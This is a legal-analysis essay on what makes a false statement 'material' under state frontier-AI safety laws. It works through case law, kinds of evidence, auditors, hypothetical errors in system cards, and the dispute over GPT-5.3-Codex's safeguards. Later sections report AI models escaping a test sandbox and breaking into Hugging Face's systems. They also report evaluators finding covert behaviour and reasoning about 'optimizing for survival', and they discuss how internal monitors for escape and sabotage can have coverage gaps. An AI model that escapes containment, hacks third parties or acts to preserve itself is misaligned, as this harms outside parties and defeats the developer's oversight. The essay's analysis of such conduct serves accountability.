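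The Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. A requirement can also be material without that label. For example, if the government orders guns without specifying that they must shoot, a seller who knows that the government routinely rejects guns that don't shoot can't call the defect immaterial.

The Court called the materiality standard "demanding" in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and treated the government's own conduct as evidence. A supplier's knowledge that officials consistently refuse to pay when a particular rule is broken is evidence that the rule is material. If officials pay a claim in full despite "actual knowledge" of a violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule isn't material.

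An AI developer will want to use the second point, perhaps by showing that California's Office of Emergency Services knew about a skipped test and did nothing. But unlike an agency that chooses to pay a bill, the office has no power to block a model, so it may do nothing because it has few options. Its inaction is good evidence that the statement was immaterial only if the office knew the truth and had a practical response available, such as questioning the developer or warning hospitals.

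*Escobar* also limits what the attorney general can argue. The Court rejected the federal government's argument that any violation was material if it would have entitled officials to refuse payment. The government had accepted at oral argument that this would cover a clinic that broke a rule about buying American-made staplers. So the attorney general shouldn't be able to prove that a false claim of compliance was material just by showing that the state could have sued over the breach. If a framework requires a safety committee to meet on Mondays and it met on a Tuesday, the state could sue, but no sensible official would. An official probably would want to act if the developer skipped a required bioweapons test.

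### Agencies with no track record

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has almost no past conduct for either side to cite. It hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

A developer can't infer much from the silence of an office that had no staff. The state can't point to a consistent practice either, so a court would have to rely more on how obviously important the fact was. In *Escobar*, the Court thought the family might well have a good case because licensing and supervision were so central to mental health care. Testing for bioweapons capability is similarly central to managing catastrophic risk.

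The best comparison will be with how the office treats developers that tell the truth, once there are such cases. Suppose five developers report that they released a model before finishing their biology tests, and the office demands an explanation from each. A sixth developer that hid the same fact would struggle to argue that it was immaterial. It would have a much better defence if the office had filed the five reports without replying.

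Officials therefore have a reason to respond in writing to problems they can't fix. The Court gave weight to whether the government had "signaled no change in position", and even a short letter of concern would be a signal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, describes the law as giving government bodies the power to verify what developers claim about risk. Which claims those bodies choose to check first would be useful evidence of what officials care about.

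A letter could also matter because it shows the developer what the agency cares about. Describing tort law, the Court noted that a fact can be material if the speaker knows this particular listener cares about it, even if a reasonable person wouldn't. Suppose an emergency agency writes to a developer asking which country its outside testers work in. Most officials might not care, but after that letter a false answer to this agency is probably material. *TSC* includes no such rule, so the argument is safest when the developer lied directly to the agency that asked.

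### Testimony, messages, experts and surveys

An official can testify about what they would have done had they known the truth. This testimony is open to doubt because the official may work for the state that is suing and knows how things turned out, and nobody can check the answer. The developer's lawyers will also ask whether the official read the statement. The testimony is much more convincing if a document from before the dispute supports it, such as a checklist with an instruction for staff to alert laboratories when a model passes a certain kind of biology test.

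Internal messages are often better evidence, because staff wrote them before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. If a biosecurity lead writes, "We can't release with this result in the system card," and the result then changes, the developer will have trouble arguing that the result didn't matter.

Staff can care about a result for reasons unrelated to safety. A message saying that a score "will look terrible next to Google's" shows that the score mattered for marketing. A court should look for signs that staff connected the result to danger, such as a delayed launch or an urgent call to the security team. A lack of messages proves little if the company's lawyers have told staff to phone instead of writing.

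Employees may bring this evidence to the state themselves. Spangler reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James's office issued an alert in September about a whistleblower portal for technology workers. The Illinois General Assembly's act also requires large developers to let employees who work on critical safety incidents raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must share those reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except any accused in them. The records could show that staff thought a problem was serious and that senior people knew about it.

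Expert witnesses can explain what an error implies, for example that a model which passed a test could guide a novice through a step that normally takes years of training. Judges generally won't let an expert tell a jury that a statement was legally material. Both sides can usually find a qualified expert, because the field has few settled methods. An expert who explains one part of the argument is harder to contradict than one who says that officials would have been alarmed.

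Surveys are common in false-advertising cases, and an attorney general could run one as an experiment. Suppose 400 hospital administrators read a summary of a system card, half in the published version and half with the error corrected. Of those who read the published version, 48% would delay connecting the model to their systems, compared with 62% of those who read the corrected one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 200.

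Surveying safety officials to compare two versions of a statement works badly because there are so few officials. If 20 officials read each version, and 9 in the first group and 12 in the second say they would act, the gap is 15 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. People also read more carefully in a survey than they do at work, and the wording of the question can suggest the answer.

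An attorney general would do best to combine these kinds of evidence. A message showing that staff feared a test result, together with an agency checklist that would have triggered a warning, makes a stronger case than a dozen officials saying afterwards that they would have wanted to know.

### Judge or jury

In federal criminal cases, a jury must decide whether a statement was material, as the Supreme Court held in *Gaudin*. The AI laws impose civil penalties, and the federal right to a jury in civil cases doesn't bind state courts, so each state's law determines whether a judge or a jury decides materiality.

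In New York, a defendant can usually have a jury trial when the plaintiff seeks only money. The state's AI law allows the attorney general to sue for a penalty and mentions no other remedy, so a developer could probably insist on a jury. The answer is less clear in California. In 2020 its Supreme Court held that companies sued for civil penalties under the state's main consumer-protection laws have no right to a jury, but those laws also allow injunctions and restitution. California's AI law provides only for a penalty, so a developer could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. Illinois courts have denied juries under the state's consumer-fraud law, which suggests that they might also deny them under its AI law.

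Whether a judge or a jury decides matters for later cases. A judge normally explains which facts were important and why, as Ostrager did in *Exxon*. A jury may simply answer yes or no, which gives the next developer very little guidance. Jurors would also have to imagine themselves as safety officials, so the state would need to spend more time explaining what such officials do.

Either side can try to settle materiality before a trial. On a motion to dismiss, as in the BP and Massey cases, the judge considers only the allegations. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed. Universal Health's opponents had won in the appeals court partly because the regulations seemed to settle materiality. The company argued that materiality was too dependent on the facts for judges to dismiss cases over it, but the Supreme Court rejected that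 argument in a footnote in *Escobar*.

According to the same footnote, people suing under the False Claims Act must plead specific facts to support materiality. State courts have their own pleading rules, but an attorney general would be wise to meet this standard anyway. A complaint that names the official, the decision and the likely response is much harder to dismiss than one that just calls a statement "material".

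Under *TSC*, a judge can decide materiality without a trial only if reasonable people couldn't disagree about it. The state should win on that issue if a developer fabricated a successful bioweapons test for a model already in public use. The developer should win if it got the test's start time wrong by an hour. If the developer reported a 12% success rate when the true rate was 19%, with no threshold nearby, the case should normally go to trial.

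Many cases will never reach a court ruling on materiality, because companies often settle. In those cases the attorney general decides, in practice, what counts as material, and the settlement may leave no public explanation of that decision. This makes it more valuable to define "material" in advance.

### New York's power to make rules

DIGIT has the clearest power to define "material". The New York State Legislature authorised it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", which probably includes explaining an undefined term. DIGIT could, for example, adopt a rule presuming that a statement is material if it misreports whether a required test took place or whether a model crossed a threshold.

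A presumption would be better than a closed list. If the rule listed the only kinds of error that count as material, developers could be careless about other kinds. The office also couldn't declare every false statement material, because that would remove the materiality requirement the legislature wrote into the law.

Even in New York, a rule might not settle the matter. Judges there often defer to an agency on technical questions but interpret ordinary legal terms themselves, and "materially" arguably involves both. DIGIT also doesn't bring the cases. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT and the new unit could disagree about what is material, and a developer would probably cite one against the other.

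The office can influence what counts as material without defining the term. If it uses its power to require extra disclosures and asks every developer how long a safeguard was switched off, the request would show that officials want to know. As in *Escobar*, that would be relevant evidence of materiality, but not enough by itself.

Illinois's act has no equivalent general rulemaking clause. California's rulemaking power is narrower than New York's and concerns federal standards for incident reporting. Either state's attorney general could still publish an enforcement policy, much as the FTC did for deceptive advertising. The policy wouldn't bind a court, but it would give developers a good idea of which errors were likely to get them sued.

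### Illinois's auditors

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor, who must report every year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act and describe any "material deviations". Section 10 contains both the disclosure duties and the false-statement clause. An auditor who finds a false sentence in a system card may therefore have to judge materiality twice, first to decide whether the sentence broke the clause and then to decide whether the breach belongs in the report.

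The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Financial auditors choose a materiality level before they examine the accounts, often about 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, that is $10 million. They plan their work around a lower figure, perhaps $7.5 million, in case several smaller errors add up to more than $10 million. The SEC's staff warned in Bulletin 99 that the percentage is only a starting point.

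Safety auditors could likewise decide what counts as material before looking at any results. For example, an auditor could decide that a skipped pre-release test is material, that a document published one day late isn't, and that an error in a filter's failure rate is material if the true rate is at least double the stated rate. Writing these decisions down first would make a bad finding harder to explain away.

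Auditors' arithmetic is harder to apply to safety errors because they have no common unit. An auditor can add a $4 million error in sales to a $7 million error in expenses and compare the total with a $10 million threshold, but can't add a skipped cyberattack test to an exaggerated claim about security. The auditor would instead have to ask whether the safety errors affect the same danger, for example whether a weak filter and a missing monitor would both help the same attacker.

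The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly barred the two from having a financial interest in each other and barred payments that depend on the results, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Two auditors could choose different levels for the same error.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and send one to the state. If the auditor calls a false statement a material deviation, that finding will help the attorney general prove materiality. If the auditor calls it immaterial, the developer will cite that in its defence. Nothing in the act makes the auditor's view binding, and courts will probably give more weight to the auditor's reasons than to its conclusion.

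### Legislatures and pending bills

A legislature could settle more than an agency or an auditor because it can specify in the statute whom a statement must matter to, such as a reasonable safety official. But a definition wouldn't end the arguments. Congress put the "natural tendency" test, familiar from *Kungys*, into the False Claims Act, and the Supreme Court still had to explain in *Escobar* how to apply it.

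Federal law could also affect the Illinois clause. The Illinois agency can designate a federal law with equivalent incident reporting and audits. A developer that follows that law then counts as complying with the Illinois act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards. If that law had its own rule on false statements, a developer might argue that the federal meaning of "material" applied. New York's version of this option covers only incident reporting.

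As of early December 2026, no state appears to have issued guidance, a draft rule or a bill defining "materially". New York may return to the subject soon, since Governor Kathy Hochul has said AI regulation will be a key topic in her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). DIGIT could also propose a definition in its yearly recommendations, which start in 2028.

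California lawmakers introduced two bills on 7 December that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill by Senator Josh Becker that would limit the computing power developers use to build more capable systems. Developers would also have to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces the false-statement clause, is one of the bill's sponsors.

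Becker's bill could make materiality easier to prove even if it doesn't change the clause, because it would let the Office of Emergency Services influence the pace of AI development. Suppose a developer told the office that its newest model couldn't improve its own training code, when tests had shown that it could. Today the attorney general would have to argue that the truth might have changed an emergency plan or led to an investigation. Under the bill, the state could also argue that the office would have slowed the developer down if it had known the truth.

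## Applying the test to errors in safety frameworks and transparency reports

Someone who finds an error in a developer's safety documents can judge it in six steps:

1. Statement: copy the exact words from the version that readers saw that day. Check that they concern catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its own framework.
2. Reader: choose a safety official, or a customer or member of the public with a real decision to make about the same risk. Name the decision.
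3. Context: collect what else that reader would have known, including any correction prominent enough to notice.
4. Weight: ask whether the truth would probably have mattered to the decision. Look first for a threshold or a required safeguard, then at probability and magnitude.
5. Kind of claim: decide whether the words state a fact, an opinion or a forecast, whether they are a half-truth, and whether they are mere puffery.
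6. Exception: ask whether the developer made the statement honestly and reasonably.

The six errors below all involve an invented developer that releases a model on 11 May. Its framework requires a 350-question virology test before release. A model that scores 60% or more must have a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology.

### A wrong release date

The developer's system card gives the release date as 12 May instead of 11 May. The error fails the first step of the test, because a release date alone isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. It would also fail the fourth, since no official would do anything differently. Even if the wrong date made the transparency report non-compliant, the penalty for a one-day error should be very small.

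The date becomes important if the developer finished the virology test on 14 May and the card gives 15 May as the release date. Readers would think the test came before release, as the framework requires, when the public had already been using an untested model for three days. The false date is then a statement about how the developer manages risk, and it hides a breach that the attorney general could act on.

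### Two points on a test

The model answers 105 of the 350 virology questions correctly, or 30%, but the card reports 98, or 28%. The SEC's staff would count the error against the developer because a test score can be measured exactly. But the error is immaterial. An official would respond to 28% and 30% in the same way, because both are far below the 60% threshold. The error is also smaller than the test's noise, since a fresh set of 350 similar questions would typically move a score near 30% by about 2.4 points.

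A two-point error would matter more near 0%. Suppose the test is a set of 50 complete simulated attacks, no earlier model has solved any, and this one solves one. If the card reports 0% instead of 2%, an official will think the model can't yet carry out a whole attack, when it sometimes can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a real score of zero on one set of simulated attack challenges run by Irregular, a security company. A developer that reported zero when its model had solved one challenge would have hidden the most informative part of the result.

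Suppose instead that the model answers 214 of the virology questions correctly, or 61%, and the card reports 207, or 59%. The developer is again wrong about seven questions, but this time the true score required a filter. If the developer released the model without one, the error is material, because an official who knew the true score would know that the public was using a model that was dangerous under the developer's own rules.

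The developer might reply that the noise is still more than two points, so nobody can reliably tell 59% from 61%. That would be a good reason to set a lower threshold or ask the model more questions, but the framework applies to the score the model got.

The error would probably be immaterial if the developer had installed the filter anyway and told readers that it was treating the model as having crossed the threshold. Readers of the card would then understand the protection correctly, even though they might be wrong about a score. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex when it applied safeguards for a level of hacking ability that it wasn't certain the model had reached.

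The case is closer if the threshold only triggers a review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence when it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level. If a model's scores stay below the "indicative thresholds", the group may recommend no further action. A false score of 59% that let a developer skip a proper review would be material. If the reviewers had the true score and gave good reasons for thinking the model wasn't dangerous, the developer would have a much better defence, though an official might still have wanted to see those reasons.

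### The role of outside evaluators

The developer writes that four outside organisations tested its safeguards before release and found no serious weakness. In fact, only one tested the safeguards, and the other three tested just what the model could do.

Evaluators often divide the work this way. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that Irregular and a US government centre tested the model's hacking ability, while Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards. OpenAI described each role separately, but a public relations department could easily shorten this to "four outside organisations tested our safeguards".

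If each evaluator has an independent 50% chance of finding a serious weakness, the weakness has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping one evaluator but only a 1 in 16 chance of escaping four. An official who wrongly believes that four evaluators looked and found nothing will underestimate the chance that a weakness was missed, so the claim that four looked is probably material. It is also too specific to be puffery.

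If three of the four had tested the safeguards, the chance would be 1 in 8, and few officials would respond differently. The developer could have avoided the problem by writing that four organisations had tested its *model*.

### An omitted failed test

The developer reports that its filter let through 0.75% of dangerous requests. It doesn't mention a second test, in which attackers could repeat each request up to 200 times and got dangerous answers to 78% of the requests.

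Both results can be true of the same filter. If each try has an independent 0.75% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 tries works is 1 − 0.9925^200, or about 78%. The 78% figure is realistic. OpenAI published a UK AI Security Institute finding that one way around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

The hypothetical developer's statement is a half-truth. The 0.75% figure is accurate, but readers will take it as a measure of how well the filter stops attackers, and determined attackers try more than once. The omission is material because an official would plan very differently for a filter that fails 78% of the time against an attacker who keeps trying.

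It would probably be immaterial if the developer had fixed the weakness before release, repeated the second test and found that the filter passed. The published figure would then fairly represent the filter the public was using.

A test can also "fail" simply because the software breaks. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of hacking ability, because of technical problems, and said so in the card. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those 34. Solving all six missing challenges would have given it 91.5% on the full set, and solving none would have given it 76.5%. A developer that did not disclose such a gap would have a good case that the omission was immaterial, unless a threshold lay between those two figures.

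### A safeguard that wasn't running

The developer's framework requires it to monitor everything its models do inside the company. The system card states that a monitor covers every use, including training, but nobody ever connected the monitor to the training runs.

This is the clearest of the six cases. An official would think that someone was watching the model for attempts to escape or sabotage its developer's work, when nobody was watching a large part of its activity. The claim is a plain statement of fact, and the framework required the missing safeguard.

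In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI said that monitoring covered all internal Codex use "using standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software that connects the model to its tools. For its later model Astra, OpenAI has announced "universal monitoring" for risky actions and misalignment, covering all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. If an employee ran a model through other software without a monitor, a claim of universal monitoring would be false, but a claim limited to standard scaffolds wouldn't.

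The answer changes if the monitor covered everything but went down for 40 minutes in 90 days, which is 0.03% of the time, and staff checked the records afterwards. An official would expect an occasional fault. But checking the records is a good substitute only if the monitor was designed to review past activity. If it was meant to stop dangerous actions as they happened, the state would need to know what the model did in those 40 minutes.

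A statement about monitoring can also mislead readers even if the monitor is running. OpenAI acknowledged in February that its internal monitoring reviewed activity only after it happened and so couldn't prevent harm. If a developer with the same system wrote only that "monitoring protects against sabotage," it would probably mislead an official deciding whether to ask for stronger controls.

### Many small errors in one direction

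Suppose none of a system card's errors is material on its own, but they all make the model look safer. The developer estimates how likely a novice is to get through five steps of making a weapon with the model's help. The true chance of success at each step is 50%, and the card gives 40%. An official might not care much about any one of these figures. But a novice has to get through all five:

- published chance: 0.4^5 = 1.0%
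- true chance: 0.5^5 = 3.1%

The developer has understated the overall chance by a factor of three. As with accounting errors, a court should consider the five together.

The defence would argue that, because the clause prohibits "a" materially false or misleading statement, each sentence has to be judged alone. An attorney general can avoid this argument by suing over the card's conclusion. If the developer summed up the five figures as "a novice would almost certainly fail", that sentence is one statement, and all the errors behind it bear on whether it misled anyone. The attorney general's case is harder if the card draws no conclusion, though a table of figures is arguably a single statement too.

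The pattern may also be evidence of dishonesty. If ten independent errors were equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous, all ten would make it look safer only about 1 time in 1,000. But errors in a system card often have a common cause. For example, a developer that counts every refusal as a wrong answer will lower the scores on all of its tests, without anyone meaning to deceive. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported full or partial refusals on 8.3% of the questions in one biology test. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

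An innocent cause helps a developer claim the good-faith exception, but it doesn't make the errors less important to the reader. The errors would matter much less if some overstated risk and others understated it, or if they concerned unrelated dangers, such as a slightly low virology score and a slightly exaggerated claim about office security. But overstating a hacking risk doesn't make up for understating a biology risk, because officials plan for the two separately.

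### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's law took effect. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

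A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's law, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The dispute is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the column listing safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI included safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, it wrote that a model could undermine the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

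OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, though it also called the wording ambiguous. In a system card note, it said it had "recently realized" that readers might think any High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this ability.

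Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

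Both readings have some support in the framework. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards in each row are meant to address the risk described in that row, and the row in question describes a model with both abilities. The critics can argue that a reader will look for OpenAI's promises in the safeguards column, which doesn't limit the safeguards to models with both abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

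In the long-range autonomy row of a second table, OpenAI called for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High capability in any of the main risk categories. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex twice, because OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI could answer that the row concerns only models with long-range autonomy, and that the column heading, "Potential response", doesn't sound like a firm promise.

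Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI listed a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it could make to show that a model was safe from misalignment. This suggests that it might have met the requirement by explaining in a safeguards report why the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. It is less clear that it could skip the report for the same reason. If OpenAI wrote misalignment reports for earlier models that were High only in biology, that would support the critics' broader reading of the second table.

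### Separating the breach from the false statement

The alleged breach of the framework doesn't depend on materiality or good faith. The attorney general would have to show that the framework required the safeguards, that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, and that the safeguards were missing. A court would have to decide whether to read the framework as OpenAI meant it or as a reasonable reader would have understood it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The same reasoning is attractive here, even though a framework isn't a contract, because the company wrote the rule and could have changed it.

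OpenAI might also argue that it had only treated the model as High and never determined that it was. But it wrote in the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so it would need to explain why some of them didn't apply.

A false-statement case would need a particular statement. Four are worth examining:

| What OpenAI said | What could make it false or misleading | What OpenAI could answer |
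|---|---|---|
| By treating the model as High, it was "activating the associated safeguards" | The framework also required safeguards against misalignment | The same card explains which ones it thought unnecessary |
| Its "intended meaning" was the narrower one | Drafts or messages from 2025 show that it meant the broader one | The words "in conjunction with" were in the framework from the start |
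| The model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy | Some proxy tests or expert reviewers pointed the other way | It disclosed that it was relying on proxies |
| It was "confident" that it complied with the law | Nobody had checked, or its own lawyers disagreed | This was an honest opinion with a reasonable basis |

All four satisfy the first step because each concerns either OpenAI's compliance with its framework or its management of a risk listed in the law, that of a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI defined "severe harm" in the framework as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much larger than the legal minimum.

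The best reader to consider when applying the test is a safety official deciding whether to ask OpenAI about its internal use of the model. A customer has less reason to care about the disputed safeguards because they protect against what the model might do inside OpenAI, though a model that escaped could harm people anywhere.

The context helps OpenAI most with the first statement, because the note about the framework's wording is in the card's section on misalignment and internal deployment, where an official would naturally look. In the same section, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring wasn't adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

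OpenAI's other launch statements were less detailed. Fortune (2026) quotes a blog post that mentioned training, automated monitoring, restricted access and enforcement. It also quotes a social media post in which chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Someone who read only those quotations would not learn about the disputed safeguards, but would also not find a claim that every required safeguard was in place.

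OpenAI also said it didn't yet have evidence of a tendency towards "such misalignment", referring to the model copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging research. A critic might object that Apollo Research had found occasional covert behaviour, and cases in which the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. But these aren't the behaviours OpenAI was referring to. Apollo had found a strong ability to sabotage, but in tests that told the model to do it. OpenAI reported these findings in the same card, so readers could judge whether its wording was too reassuring.

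How much the error matters depends on which reading of the framework is right. Under OpenAI's reading, the company left out nothing it had promised, but under the critics' reading, the card gave the wrong impression about a required safeguard against a model that might be able to hack past its developer's controls. An official would probably want to know that, and not just because the state could sue over the breach. The July attack described below doesn't establish how dangerous GPT-5.3-Codex was, because it involved later models, and a court has to judge the statements by the circumstances in February.

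The four statements are also different kinds of claim. The first is mainly factual, but its truth depends on how one reads the framework. The second is about what OpenAI's staff had meant, so internal records could disprove it. The third is a limited report of test results, and would have been much riskier if OpenAI had said that the model *had no* long-range autonomy. The fourth is an opinion. Readers would expect OpenAI to have looked into the question before giving it, particularly because Midas had just accused the company of breaking the law.

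The important evidence for the good-faith exception would be the drafts of the 2025 framework, the record of the Safety Advisory Group's decision, and anything showing when staff first noticed the ambiguity. If someone had raised the ambiguity months earlier and OpenAI had still planned to apply the broader rule, the note would look like an excuse. If the drafts consistently treated the two abilities together, OpenAI would have a strong defence for the second statement and probably for the first.

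On the public evidence, a false-statement case looks harder for the state than a case about the breach, because OpenAI itself disclosed most of the relevant facts. The internal records could change that assessment.

### Later allegations about OpenAI's framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, this is the policy document that California's law requires. OpenAI might therefore argue that the Preparedness Framework was never legally binding, but it would then have to identify another framework in force in February. Nolan doesn't report that OpenAI made this argument at the time.

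In the new framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and giving it a tier from one to three for each. By September it had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. Midas replied that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

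This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see whether a system card gives a tier. But it is weaker as a false-statement claim, because a developer that publishes no tier has only stayed silent. The attorney general could more easily sue over a breach of the framework or a missing summary. The false-statement clause would matter if OpenAI had falsely said it completed every assessment in its framework, or if it had promised the tiers without intending to assign them.

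### An incident that drew in the attorneys general

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing.

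On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any about its public statements on the intrusion, and to protect employees who reported problems. They also asked it to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could test safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but didn't mention a frontier AI law. None of them represented California, New York or Illinois.

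California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. State officials said it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to KQED, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

A developer can violate the false-statement clause even when no reportable incident has occurred. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on the allegations. Such an assurance could well concern catastrophic risk, because the same controls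 would have to contain a model capable of a much more destructive attack.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public-nuisance law, but not its AI law. This may be because the state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, and the AI law provides only for a penalty. Some private plaintiffs can also sue under the unfair competition law. Four nonprofit groups did so that month against OpenAI and four other developers, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

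Other statements about an incident like this would matter just as much to the people affected but fall outside the clause. Suppose a developer's models break into a hospital's computers and copy the records of 200,000 patients, without disrupting anyone's treatment. The developer announces that the models copied nothing. Patients would want the truth so they could watch for fraud, and the hospital would need it to decide whom to warn. The statement is material by any ordinary test. But although the AI laws list autonomous cyberattacks, copying these records wouldn't cause nearly enough physical harm or property damage to count as a catastrophe. If the developer said nothing about the danger of a larger attack or how it guards against one, the attorney general would have to sue under a privacy or consumer-protection law instead.
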